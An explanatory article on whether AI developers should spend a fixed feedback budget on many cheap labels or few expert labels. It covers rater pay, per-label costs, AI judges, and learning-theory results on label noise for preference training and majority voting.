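# Many cheap labels or few expert labels: how to spend a fixed feedback budget in AI alignment

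## What is being traded, and what do the two kinds of label cost?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the practical work depends on human feedback, in which people read a model's answers and record which ones are good. A *label* is one recorded judgement about one item, such as "correct" or "answer A is better than answer B". The companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use labels to train and test their models.

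The people who supply labels differ in knowledge and price. Almost anyone can judge which of two emails is more polite, but judging which of two treatment plans is safer takes medical training, and doctors cost more per hour than the general public. A company with a fixed feedback budget can therefore buy many labels with a higher error rate or a smaller number with a lower one. *Cheap labels* come from non-expert raters or from an *AI judge*, a language model that labels answers instead of a person. *Expert labels* come from people with professional knowledge of the subject. Expert labels can still be wrong, and how much accuracy the extra money buys depends on the task.

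### From one judgement to a trained model

The most direct way to teach a language model is a *demonstration*, in which a person writes the answer a good model would give and the model learns to produce answers like it. Demonstrations take a long time to make. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes one such project through the experience of a writer with the pseudonym Katya. She worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells the training data they produce to AI developers. A few hundred people made up questions that a chatbot user might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours.

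A *preference pair* consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Its appeal is that comparing two answers is usually quicker than writing one. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and a model writes two answers. The cautious one explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of the tablets less effective, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The careless one tells the user to go ahead. A rater picks the cautious answer. The data set then records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the rater's reasons.

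The next step is a *reward model*, a model that learns from many such pairs to give any answer a score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe the standard method, which goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The reward model scores each answer separately, and the difference between the scores becomes a probability that the winner is the better answer:

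P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of winner − score of loser)))

Training adjusts the reward model so that P rises for the pairs in the data. Suppose a rater picked the cautious answer, but the untrained model scores it 0.2 and the careless answer 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so P is about 0.38. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a force proportional to 1 − P, here 0.62. If the scores later reach 1.5 and −0.5, P is 0.88 and the force has shrunk to 0.12. The formula doesn't account for whether the rater was right. If a tired or uninformed rater had picked the careless answer, training would have raised its score and lowered the cautious answer's.

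The last stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The language model answers a large number of new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. No person needs to read these answers. The rater's choice about ibuprofen affects the finished chatbot through the reward model, combined with everyone else's choices, and influences answers to questions that no rater saw. This is why labels are worth a good deal of money, and why a mistake in them can affect those answers too.

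Developers can skip the reward model for some tasks. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a stored one, and in programming, it can run the code against a set of tests. Liu and colleagues note that simple rules of this kind often fail to capture complex human preferences. 凤凰网 gives examples from office work. A computer can check whether code runs, but no objective test can settle whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good. Somebody must first work out each stored answer, but it can then be used to score any number of attempts, whereas a preference label covers only two. The choice between cheap and expert labels matters most for tasks that a program can't check in these ways.

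### The budget equation

Let a company buy N cheap labels at price c and M expert labels at price d, with a total budget B. Then

N × c + M × d = B.

With $30,000, the company can buy 60,000 cheap labels at $0.50 each, 2,000 expert labels at $15 each, or a mix, such as 30,000 cheap labels and 1,000 expert ones. Each expert label costs as much as d/c = 30 cheap ones. This number is the *cost ratio*.

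Choosing between cheap and expert labels requires both the cost ratio and the *exchange rate*, the number of cheap labels that teach a model as much as one expert label. If the exchange rate is 10 and the cost ratio is 30, an expert label costs the company $15, but it could get the same benefit from $5 of cheap labels, so it should buy cheap ones. If the exchange rate is 100, it should buy expert ones. The exchange rate may also change as the company buys more labels, in which case a mixture can be better than buying only one kind. The cost ratio should be much easier to find than the exchange rate because it depends only on prices, but nearly all published prices are hourly wages, which are not the same as the price of a label.

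### What raters earn per hour

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, has the broadest recent figures. It collects the public listings of companies that hire people for AI training, and on 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median for mathematics and science was $90 an hour, and medians at individual companies ran from $37 to $114. Company medians for US-eligible roles in law, medicine and finance varied far more, with $24 at Volga Partners and $300 at Surge AI.

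These are advertised rates, and they aren't weighted by how many people are hired at each one. Still, better reporting supports the high end. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story from October, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

Good figures for generalists are scarcer. Lu (2025) reports in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* that entry-level raters earn $15 an hour and the best-paid experts earn $500 or more. Lu writes for a company that sells recruiting software, so the numbers deserve some caution. The closest entry on the rate card is for English-language roles, where company medians run from $12 to $160. That range is too wide for a single group of workers, so the category evidently mixes people with ordinary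 fluency and people with a profession. Katya, whose background was in journalism and marketing, first came across Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Pay varies continuously between the generalist's $15 and the attorney's $400, and the term "expert" covers most of that range.

Actual payments provide a check on the advertised rates. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story. That is about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Either most contractors work only a few hours at a time or many earn much less than the advertised medians. Both are probably true, but the average doesn't show how much each contributes.

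A developer that hires raters through a company like Mercor also pays that company's margin, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as a flat percentage fee. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on a financial document. So the developer pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar a rater earns. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main expense, the developer would then pay about $1.85 in 2027 and $2.27 in 2030 for each dollar a rater earns.

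If a percentage fee applies equally to generalists and experts, it multiplies both prices by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. It does make all human labels more expensive relative to those from an AI judge, which a developer can run on its own machines.

Lu, citing a 2025 investigation by Time magazine, puts the total labeling budget of each major AI developer at roughly $1 billion a year. That would be about 5% of the $19.18 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, according to TechSpot. Mercor's accounts make the estimate plausible. The company, one of several suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which 91%, or about $559 million, came from model developers. Fortune had already reported in 2024 that hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data was pushing up developers' costs.

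### What a label costs

The cost of a label is the rater's hourly pay multiplied by the time the label takes. A generalist on $15 an hour who spends two minutes on a preference pair produces a label for $0.50. A scientist on $90 an hour who spends ten minutes produces one for $15. The scientist is paid six times as much per hour and takes five times as long, so the scientist's label costs thirty times as much. Comparing hourly pay alone would leave out the factor of five that comes from time.

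The table applies this to some of the rates above. The minutes are assumptions for the sake of illustration, not measurements.

| Rater | Pay per hour | Minutes per label | Price per label | Cost ratio against a $0.50 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | $15 | 2 | $0.50 | 1 |
| Scientist, quick judgement | $90 | 2 | $3.00 | 6 |
| Scientist, careful judgement | $90 | 10 | $15.00 | 30 |
| Physicist, checking a derivation | $170 | 15 | $42.50 | 85 |
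| Attorney, reading a contract | $400 | 20 | $133.33 | 267 |

Experts probably do take longer on the work that developers send them, because they are given harder items, such as derivations and contracts, that take anyone time to read. On the same item, an expert may well be faster. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous dose at a glance, while a conscientious layperson has to look it up. If the pharmacist earns $90 an hour and needs two minutes, while the layperson earns $15 an hour and needs six, the labels cost $3.00 and $1.50, a cost ratio of only 2. The thirtyfold gap compares a careful expert with a quick generalist, so part of it reflects the difference in care.

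A developer can require any annotator to take care. Liu and colleagues required their human annotators to use a search engine whenever judging a pair depended on a question of fact, and to have a language model run the code whenever it depended on whether a program worked. Rules like these make each label more expensive even if the same people do the labelling. A developer that wants to know its own cost ratio would do best to give both groups the same sample of items under the same rules, and time them.

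Labels also cost more than the wages paid for labelling time. Before Katya could start, she had an interview with an AI system, waited some weeks for an offer, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Other people then reviewed her finished work. Two days after she began, the project paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over.

Such costs might raise the price as follows, again using invented but moderate figures. Suppose a second expert rechecks one expert label in three, which adds $5 to the average $15 label. Each expert also spends two paid hours on tests and instructions, then produces 60 labels over the project, which adds another $3 per label and brings the total to $23. Among generalists, suppose a colleague rechecks one label in ten and an hour of paid instruction is spread over 600 labels. Their price rises from $0.50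 to about $0.58, so the cost ratio is now about 40. If the project stops after an expert has made only 12 labels, the instruction time alone adds $15 to each label and the ratio passes 60. Expert labels are therefore especially expensive in narrow fields, where projects tend to be short.

If we also include the supplier's margin, so that each dollar of pay costs the buyer $1.50, the $30,000 from the earlier example buys about 870 expert labels or 34,800 cheap ones. The simple wage calculation gave 2,000 or 60,000.

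Delay matters as well as price. The pairs in a data set usually contain answers from a version of the model under training. If the labels take two months to arrive, the model may by then have stopped making the mistakes the raters marked and started making others. Generalists are easier to find at short notice than experts, and an AI judge is available immediately.

### The price of an AI judge

An AI judge's label costs as much as running the model once. Developers pay for this by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose the judge reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, prompt and answers, then writes 500 tokens of reasoning and a verdict. At illustrative prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the label costs $0.009. A generalist's label at $0.50 costs about 55 times as much, and an expert's at $15 about 1,700 times as much. The AI judge's accuracy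 varies a good deal by subject.

That price is for one judgement from one model. Liu and colleagues had several strong models judge each pair repeatedly, took each model's most consistent verdict, and combined these verdicts to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. They also included similar human-labelled pairs in the prompts, which made the prompts longer. If five models each judged a pair eight times, which is a plausible setup, one label would take 40 runs and cost $0.36, not far below the generalist's price.

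Even when c is below a cent, the budget equation still constrains labelling if N is large. The Skywork collection holds 40 million preference pairs. One judgement on each would cost $360,000 at the price assumed here, and forty judgements on each would cost $14.4 million. Liu and colleagues concluded that labelling all of their data, even by machine, could be prohibitively expensive and also unnecessary. For most of the data, they kept a pair without a new judgement when their existing reward model confidently predicted its existing label.

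### What AI developers have bought

The clearest public case of a developer moving money from one kind of label to the other is xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from the team that labels data for Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cited messages seen by Business Insider. The team had about 1,500 members, and xAI had tested their skills before the layoffs, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI told staff by email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". It also announced publicly that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, with openings in fields such as medicine and finance.

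After cutting its generalists and announcing the shift, xAI was still recruiting specialists the following spring, when Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) found listings for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. By early June it had stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), which cites people with knowledge of the matter. Days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that still included hundreds of experts, under a new head.

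The episode is weak evidence of how many generalist labels an expert label is worth. xAI had used both kinds and chose experts, perhaps because it found their labels more valuable. But it may also have dismissed generalists because an AI judge could now do their work, because it wanted to sell to banks, or because it wanted to save money. The hiring pause nine months later fits saving money at least as well as it fits replacing generalists with an AI judge. xAI has published no comparison of models trained on the two kinds of label. It is also unusual in putting specialists on its own staff, while its rivals mostly use contractors from outside firms.

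The market for those outside firms' work is moving towards expertise. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September and $2 billion in June 2026. Some of this growth may have come from customers who left a competitor, Scale AI, after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing an investment that valued the company at $20 billion, so he had a commercial interest in making this argument. According to the same announcement, Mercor's network has more than five million experts, about 30,000 of whom (0.6%) work in a given week.

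Non-experts still do this work. On Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for data work, experts make up 30% of participants. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the people on better-paid projects as professionals who have lost their jobs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second income and recent graduates with advanced degrees. After her first project collapsed, Katya took another from Mercor and spent a Sunday night rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone. Mercor sells expertise, but a generalist could have supplied the kind of labels she made that night.

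## How many error-prone labels equal one expert label if errors are random?

Whether an expert label is worth 30 times the price of a cheap one depends on how many cheap labels it can replace. Learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a learner needs, gives a formula for this number if mistakes are random. The formula goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). In the paper's running example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and records who was smuggling. Some records are wrong because now and then the search misses a hidden stash or turns up contraband planted in an innocent person's bag.

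In Angluin and Laird's model, items come from a fixed population, and each receives one of two labels. Each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. This *error rate* is the same for every item. Theorists call this *random classification noise*. The model requires η to be below one half, because labels that are wrong half the time provide no information.

Real raters don't quite fit this model, because they find some items harder than others and share misconceptions. But the model is simple enough to solve, and the answer is a useful baseline.

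### Why the best rule still looks best

Suppose a learner has a list of candidate rules, each of which assigns a label to every item. If all the labels in the data were correct, the learner could eliminate any rule that contradicted one of them. But when the data contain errors, a single wrong label can eliminate the correct rule. Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

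To see why this works, let e be a rule's true error, the share of items it gets wrong. The rule can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)η. (If both are wrong they agree, since there are only two possible labels.) Adding these gives

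measured disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a rule with more true error has a higher expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Ranking the rules by expected disagreement therefore gives the same order as ranking them by true error. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this holds even when no rule on the list is perfect.

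Random label errors shrink the measured difference between rules. Suppose one rule is perfect and another is wrong on 10% of items. With error-free labels, they disagree with 0% and 10% of the labels, a gap of ten points. If 30% of the labels are wrong, they disagree with 30% and 34%, a gap of four points. If 45% are wrong, they disagree with 45% and 46%, a gap of one point. A gap that small can easily be missed in a small sample, so the learner needs more labels to detect it.

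### How many labels that takes

Angluin and Laird proved how many are enough. In the slightly tidier form that Diochnos gives, the number is

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Here m is the number of labels, |H| is the number of rules on the list, and ln is the natural logarithm. The tolerance ε is the true error the chosen rule must stay below, and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to find such a rule. The theorem assumes the correct rule is on the list.

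The proof uses one outside result, Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent yes-or-no observations, the chance that the measured proportion differs from the true proportion by ξ or more is at most 2 exp(−2mξ²).

1. Call a rule bad if its true error is ε or more. By the identity above, the correct rule has an expected disagreement of η, and every bad rule has at least η + ε(1 − 2η).
2. If every rule's measured disagreement falls within half that gap of its expected value, no bad rule can beat the correct one. So set ξ = ε(1 − 2η)/2.
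3. For any single rule, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a larger miss at no more than 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2).
4. Require this to be at most δ/|H|. The chance of a large miss anywhere on the list is then at most δ, and solving for m gives the formula.

The square on (1 − 2η) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which halving the gap between two rules quadruples the labels needed to tell them apart.

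For a list of a million rules, a tolerance of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,500 labels if they are error-free. It gives about 4,300 at a 5% error rate, about 21,900 at 30%, and about 350,000 at 45%. The length of the list hardly matters because the formula uses only its logarithm.

The learner doesn't have to know η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η, so the lowest disagreement rate among the rules on the list is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird use this in a procedure that guesses a ceiling for η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing more labels each time until the data support the guess. This adds little to the total number of labels.

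Laird later improved the bound so that it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which substantially reduces the number of labels but doesn't change the dependence on η. No method can avoid that dependence in the worst case. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that any learner needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²) labels. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is, which replaces the count of rules when the family is infinite. The proof covers learners that run on quantum computers, which can do whatever ordinary learners can, so it covers ordinary learners too.

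### The exchange rate

Now suppose a company wants the same tolerance and the same confidence from either kind of label. Everything in the bound cancels except the error rates:

exchange rate = ((1 − 2η of experts) / (1 − 2η of cheap raters))².

| Error rate of cheap labels | Exchange rate if experts are wrong 5% of the time | Exchange rate if experts are wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 1 |
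| 30% | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 20 | 9 |
| 45% | 81 | 36 |
| 49% | 2,025 | 900 |

As the error rate of cheap labels increases, the number needed to match one expert label rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A company that estimates the error rate at 20% when it is actually 25% makes a small mistake, but one that estimates 40% when it is actually 45% overvalues every cheap label by a factor of four.

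Cheap labels are the better buy if the cost ratio exceeds the exchange rate. At a cost ratio of 30, they are the better buy if 40% of them are wrong, but not if 45% are. The formula also gives the break-even error rate for any cost ratio. The next table lists it for the illustrative ratios worked out earlier, assuming experts are wrong 5% of the time.

| Expert label | Cost ratio | Cheap labels are the better buy if their error rate is below |
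|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, against a careful layperson | 2 | 18% |
| Scientist, quick judgement | 6 | 32% |
| Scientist, careful judgement | 30 | 42% |
| Physicist, checking a derivation | 85 | 45% |
| Attorney, reading a contract | 267 | 47% |

The last row implies that a company should pay generalists to judge contracts even if they are right only 54% of the time, which is hard to believe. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the generalists' mistakes are independent and cancel out over a large sample. That assumption is doubtful because people who can't follow a contract are more likely to misread the same clause.

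The formula implies that a batch of n labels is equivalent to n(1 − 2η)² error-free labels. The earlier $30,000 budget bought 60,000 cheap labels or 2,000 expert ones. At a 30% error rate, the cheap labels are equivalent to 9,600 error-free labels, while the expert labels, at 5%, are equivalent to 1,620. At a 45% error rate, the cheap labels are equivalent to only 600. This conversion doesn't depend on how many labels the company already has, so if errors are random, the whole budget should go to whichever source gives the equivalent of more error-free labels per dollar.

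Cheap raters differ in how often they make mistakes. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, gave each crowd worker a separate error rate. If a company assigns items to workers at random, the formula uses the crowd's average error rate. They also describe a way to find the good workers first. Several workers label a small set of items, and the majority vote on each item is taken as the answer. The company then tests everyone against these answers and gives the main job to the best workers.

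Finding the most accurate members of a crowd can save many labels. If the crowd is wrong 40% of the time on average but a few members are wrong only 10% of the time, one label from those few is worth 16 from the crowd at large. Finding them adds a cost, but Heinecke and Reyzin show that this cost doesn't grow as the tolerance ε gets stricter, whereas labeling errors multiply the number of labels needed for the entire job. A company might therefore find its "experts" among people it already pays the generalist rate.

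### From bounds to real training

The exchange rate is a ratio of two bounds, and the bound for experts is looser because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how much less their labels vary than coin tosses when they are wrong only 5% of the time. A tighter calculation compares each bad rule with the correct one only on the items where the two differ, and it replaces (1 − 2η)² with 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)). Against these experts, the exchange rates for error rates of 30%, 40% and 45% are then about 7, 28 and 113, instead of 5, 20 and 81. The two versions never differ by more than a factor of two, which is tolerable if the cost ratio is far from the exchange rate but leaves close cases undecided.

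Another difficulty is that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be very slow. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known or likely, even for simple rules of the form "yes if all of these features are present". Sometimes a faster method exists but needs more data. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) studied halfspaces, which are rules that divide items with a flat boundary, in cases where no item is too close to the boundary. In principle, the number of labels needs to grow only with 1/ε, but they found evidence that any efficient algorithm needs a number that grows with 1/ε².

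Neural networks learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers a little at a time, starting from whatever they learned before, rather than by searching a list of rules. Still, the advice to fit the labels as they stand seems to hold up fairly well. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that training as if no labels were wrong is close to the best possible strategy under a broad model of label errors. In its experiment, a simple linear classifier fitted to features from a network that had learned from unlabelled images set a record on CIFAR-N, a collection of small photographs with real human labelling mistakes. These results support the method behind the formula but don't confirm the exchange rates, which should serve only as a guide to real training.

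### Error rates that vary by item

Under random classification noise, a rater is as likely to misjudge an easy item as a hard one. *Massart noise* instead lets each item x have its own error rate η(x), as long as no rate exceeds a ceiling η_max that is below one half. Errors on different items are still independent.

The correct rule still comes out on top. Take an item that some other rule gets wrong. That rule disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η(x), and the correct rule disagrees with probability η(x), so the mistake costs the wrong rule an extra 1 − 2η(x). This is never less than 1 − 2η_max. The gap in step 1 of the proof is therefore at least ε(1 − 2η_max), and the rest of the argument goes through with η_max in place of η. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) states a similar result for infinite families of rules, with the same factor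 of 1/(1 − 2η_max)². (If some items have error rates above one half, the correct rule can lose, and more labels won't help.)

However, errors that are more common on some items than others can change the ranking of imperfect rules. Suppose rule A is wrong on 10% of items, all so easy that raters never mislabel them, and rule B is wrong on 20% of items, all so hard that raters mislabel 40% of them. A's mistakes add ten percentage points to its disagreement with the labels. B's mistakes add only 20% × (60% − 40%), or four points, because B disagrees with 60% of the labels on the hard items, while a correct rule would disagree with 40%. B therefore looks better than A although it makes twice as many mistakes. This would do no harm if the learner could always find the correct rule, but a trained model is never exactly correct, so labels with this pattern of errors favour models that fail on the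 hard items.

The exchange rate also varies by item. Suppose cheap raters have an error rate of 10% on nine items in ten and 45% on the rest. Their average error rate is 13.5%, so about 1.5 of their labels equal one label from an expert who is wrong 5% of the time on every item. But the exchange rate is 1.3 on the easy items and 81 on the hard ones. If an expert label costs 30 times as much as a cheap one, a company that went by the average would buy only cheap labels and get poor value on the hard items, which are the ones people hire experts to label.

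Massart noise also makes learning computationally harder. Many learning algorithms use only averages over the data, and a standard conversion makes them tolerant of random classification noise. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that this conversion fails when error rates differ between items. Efficient algorithms exist for halfspaces, but their guarantees are weak. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives one that finds a rule whose disagreement with the labels is at most η_max + ε. In the example just given, the correct rule would disagree with 13.5% of labels, while the guarantee would permit 45%.

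### Preference pairs

A preference label is also a choice between two options, and a random error swaps the winner and the loser. But here training has to estimate how much better one answer is than another, and even well-informed raters disagree. Random flips add to this disagreement. If 80% of informed raters would choose the cautious answer about ibuprofen, and 30% of labels then flip, the cautious answer wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. Its margin above 50% falls from 30 points to 12, so the flips have again multiplied it by 1 − 2η = 0.4.

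In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) worked out how random label errors affect direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula but bases an answer's score on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. Training reduces a penalty, the *loss*, which is high when the model gives the recorded winner a low probability of being better.

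Flipped labels distort this loss. If the flip rate η is known, the following version removes the distortion on average:

corrected loss = ((1 − η) × loss on the label as recorded − η × loss on the label reversed) / (1 − 2η).

When 30% of labels are wrong (η = 0.3), the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss on the reversed label. On average, this equals the loss on the right label, because the wrong label's loss gets an average weight of 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0 and the right label's loss gets 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1. However, the correction makes the loss vary more from pair to pair. At η = 0.45 the multipliers are 5.5 and −4.5, so the learner needs many more pairs to average out the variation.

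Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the trained model's error is at most on the order of (1/(1 − 2η)) × √(d/n), where d is now the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping this bound the same as with error-free labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs. This is the Angluin–Laird factor, so the same exchange-rate formula applies to preference pairs.

The full result holds for a simplified language model in which, roughly, only the last layer learns. It also requires the model's initial answers to be varied enough to reveal what raters like, and the flip rate to be known. In practice, the researchers would tune the flip rate by trying different values on held-out data.

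No estimator can avoid the penalty as the flip rate η approaches one half. The evidence comes from work on privacy, where a program deliberately flips some of the raters' labels so that nobody can be sure what any one rater chose. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) proved that the squared error of any reward estimate under such a scheme is at least on the order of (d/n) × (1 + η²/(1 − 2η)²). They also built an estimator that matches this limit's dependence on privacy and sample size.

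*Provably Robust DPO* tested the corrected loss on 10,000 preference pairs. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO earned an average classifier score of 0.99 when trained on the clean labels and 0.88 when trained on the noisy ones. The corrected loss brought the score back to 0.99. By the formula, the 10,000 noisy labels were worth only 400 clean ones, so 400 clean labels were probably plenty for such an easy task. The researchers had also removed pairs whose answers were nearly equal. The experiment shows that the correction can work, but it doesn't measure how many noisy labels equal one clean label.

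Most developers train without correcting for label errors. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses that case for DPO and two related methods, assuming that training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does. If the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters inside the model, its error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate η comes within about C√(ln n / n) of one half, where n is the number of training pairs and C is a constant that grows as the clusters become less distinct. The number of pairs needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², the same factor as before. Im and Li also cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular public set of preference pairs, are wrong, and at a flip rate of 25% a label is worth about a quarter of a clean one.

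Flips probably aren't uniform in real data, because raters confuse two similar answers more often than two very different ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair and adjusts the pair's influence on training accordingly. A pair with a 50% flip probability has no influence, and above 50% the method can treat the recorded loser as the winner. This would handle a mixture of easy and hard pairs better than a single correction for the whole data set, if the estimates for individual pairs are good.

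## Should cheap labels go to several votes per item or to more items?

A company with 60,000 cheap labels can put one on each of 60,000 items, or put three on each of 20,000 items and keep the majority answer. Majority voting makes each recorded label more accurate but leaves the model fewer items to learn from. If errors are random and new items are free, in theory it is better to spread the labels out. That can change if items cost money, raters differ in accuracy, or the training method is imperfect.

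### What a vote gains and loses

Suppose three raters judge an item independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. Five votes give 83.7% and seven give 87.4%, so each extra pair of votes adds less than the pair before.

The measure from the previous section, (1 − 2η)², converts this accuracy into value for training. One label with a 30% error rate is worth 0.16 of an error-free label, so three of them on different items are worth 0.48. If all three go to the same item, their majority vote has an error rate of 21.6% and is worth 0.32, a third less.

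Part of the loss comes from ignoring the margin. A unanimous vote is right 93% of the time, while a 2–1 vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single label. If training gives unanimous items more weight, the three votes are worth 0.37. The rest of the loss comes from later votes on an item partly repeating information from the first.

Heinecke and Reyzin compared taking one label per item from random raters with collecting enough votes per item to make every label almost certainly right. The two approaches need about the same number of labels in total, but voting does slightly worse.

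### When items cost money

A preference pair costs very little if users supply the prompt and a model writes the answers. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, two 500-token answers cost one cent, against $0.50 for a generalist's label. Other items are expensive, for example when a specialist has to write the problem or an AI agent has to work for an hour to produce the record that raters judge. The company pays for each such item once, no matter how many votes it collects on that item.

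Suppose an item costs $1.50, a vote costs $0.50, and raters are wrong 30% of the time. The table shows what $30,000 buys.

| Votes per item | Cost of item and votes | Items | Equivalent error-free labels | Equivalent if items were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 15,000 | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| 3 | $3.00 | 10,000 | 3,230 | 6,450 |
| 5 | $4.00 | 7,500 | 3,410 | 5,450 |
| 7 | $5.00 | 6,000 | 3,360 | 4,790 |

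Five votes per item are now the best choice, worth 42% more than single labels. For these raters, three votes beat one once an item costs about as much as a label. If raters are wrong only 10% of the time, the item has to cost about four times as much as a label, because there are few errors for extra votes to correct. If they are wrong 45% of the time, it only has to cost 0.6 times as much as a label.

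Item costs also strengthen the case for experts. Suppose cheap raters are wrong 40% of the time, while experts charge $15 per label and are wrong 5% of the time. If items are free, $30,000 buys the equivalent of 2,400 error-free labels from the cheap raters and 1,620 from the experts. If each item costs $1.50, the same budget buys the equivalent of about 1,100 from the cheap raters, with the best number of votes per item, and about 1,470 from the experts.

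An AI judge's label costs $0.009, slightly less than the one-cent pair, so several votes per pair would be worthwhile if the errors were independent. Repeated runs of one model probably share many mistakes, so the extra votes should come from different models. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget when the AI judges differ in price and reliability and the items differ in difficulty.

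### When the training method handles errors badly

The (1 − 2η)² measure assumes a learner that makes good use of noisy labels. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested ordinary decision trees, which classify an item through a series of simple questions, on 12 data sets with some correct labels flipped at random to imitate raters' mistakes.

On a data set about mushrooms, where items were free and raters were right 60% of the time, adding votes to the same 100 items worked better than labeling new ones. The formula predicts the opposite, since by its estimate 5,100 single labels are worth about 200 error-free ones, while 100 items with 51 votes each are worth only about 73. This may have happened because a decision tree can keep adding questions until it fits individual wrong labels. When raters were right 80% of the time and the comparison began with 50 items, labeling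 new items worked better.

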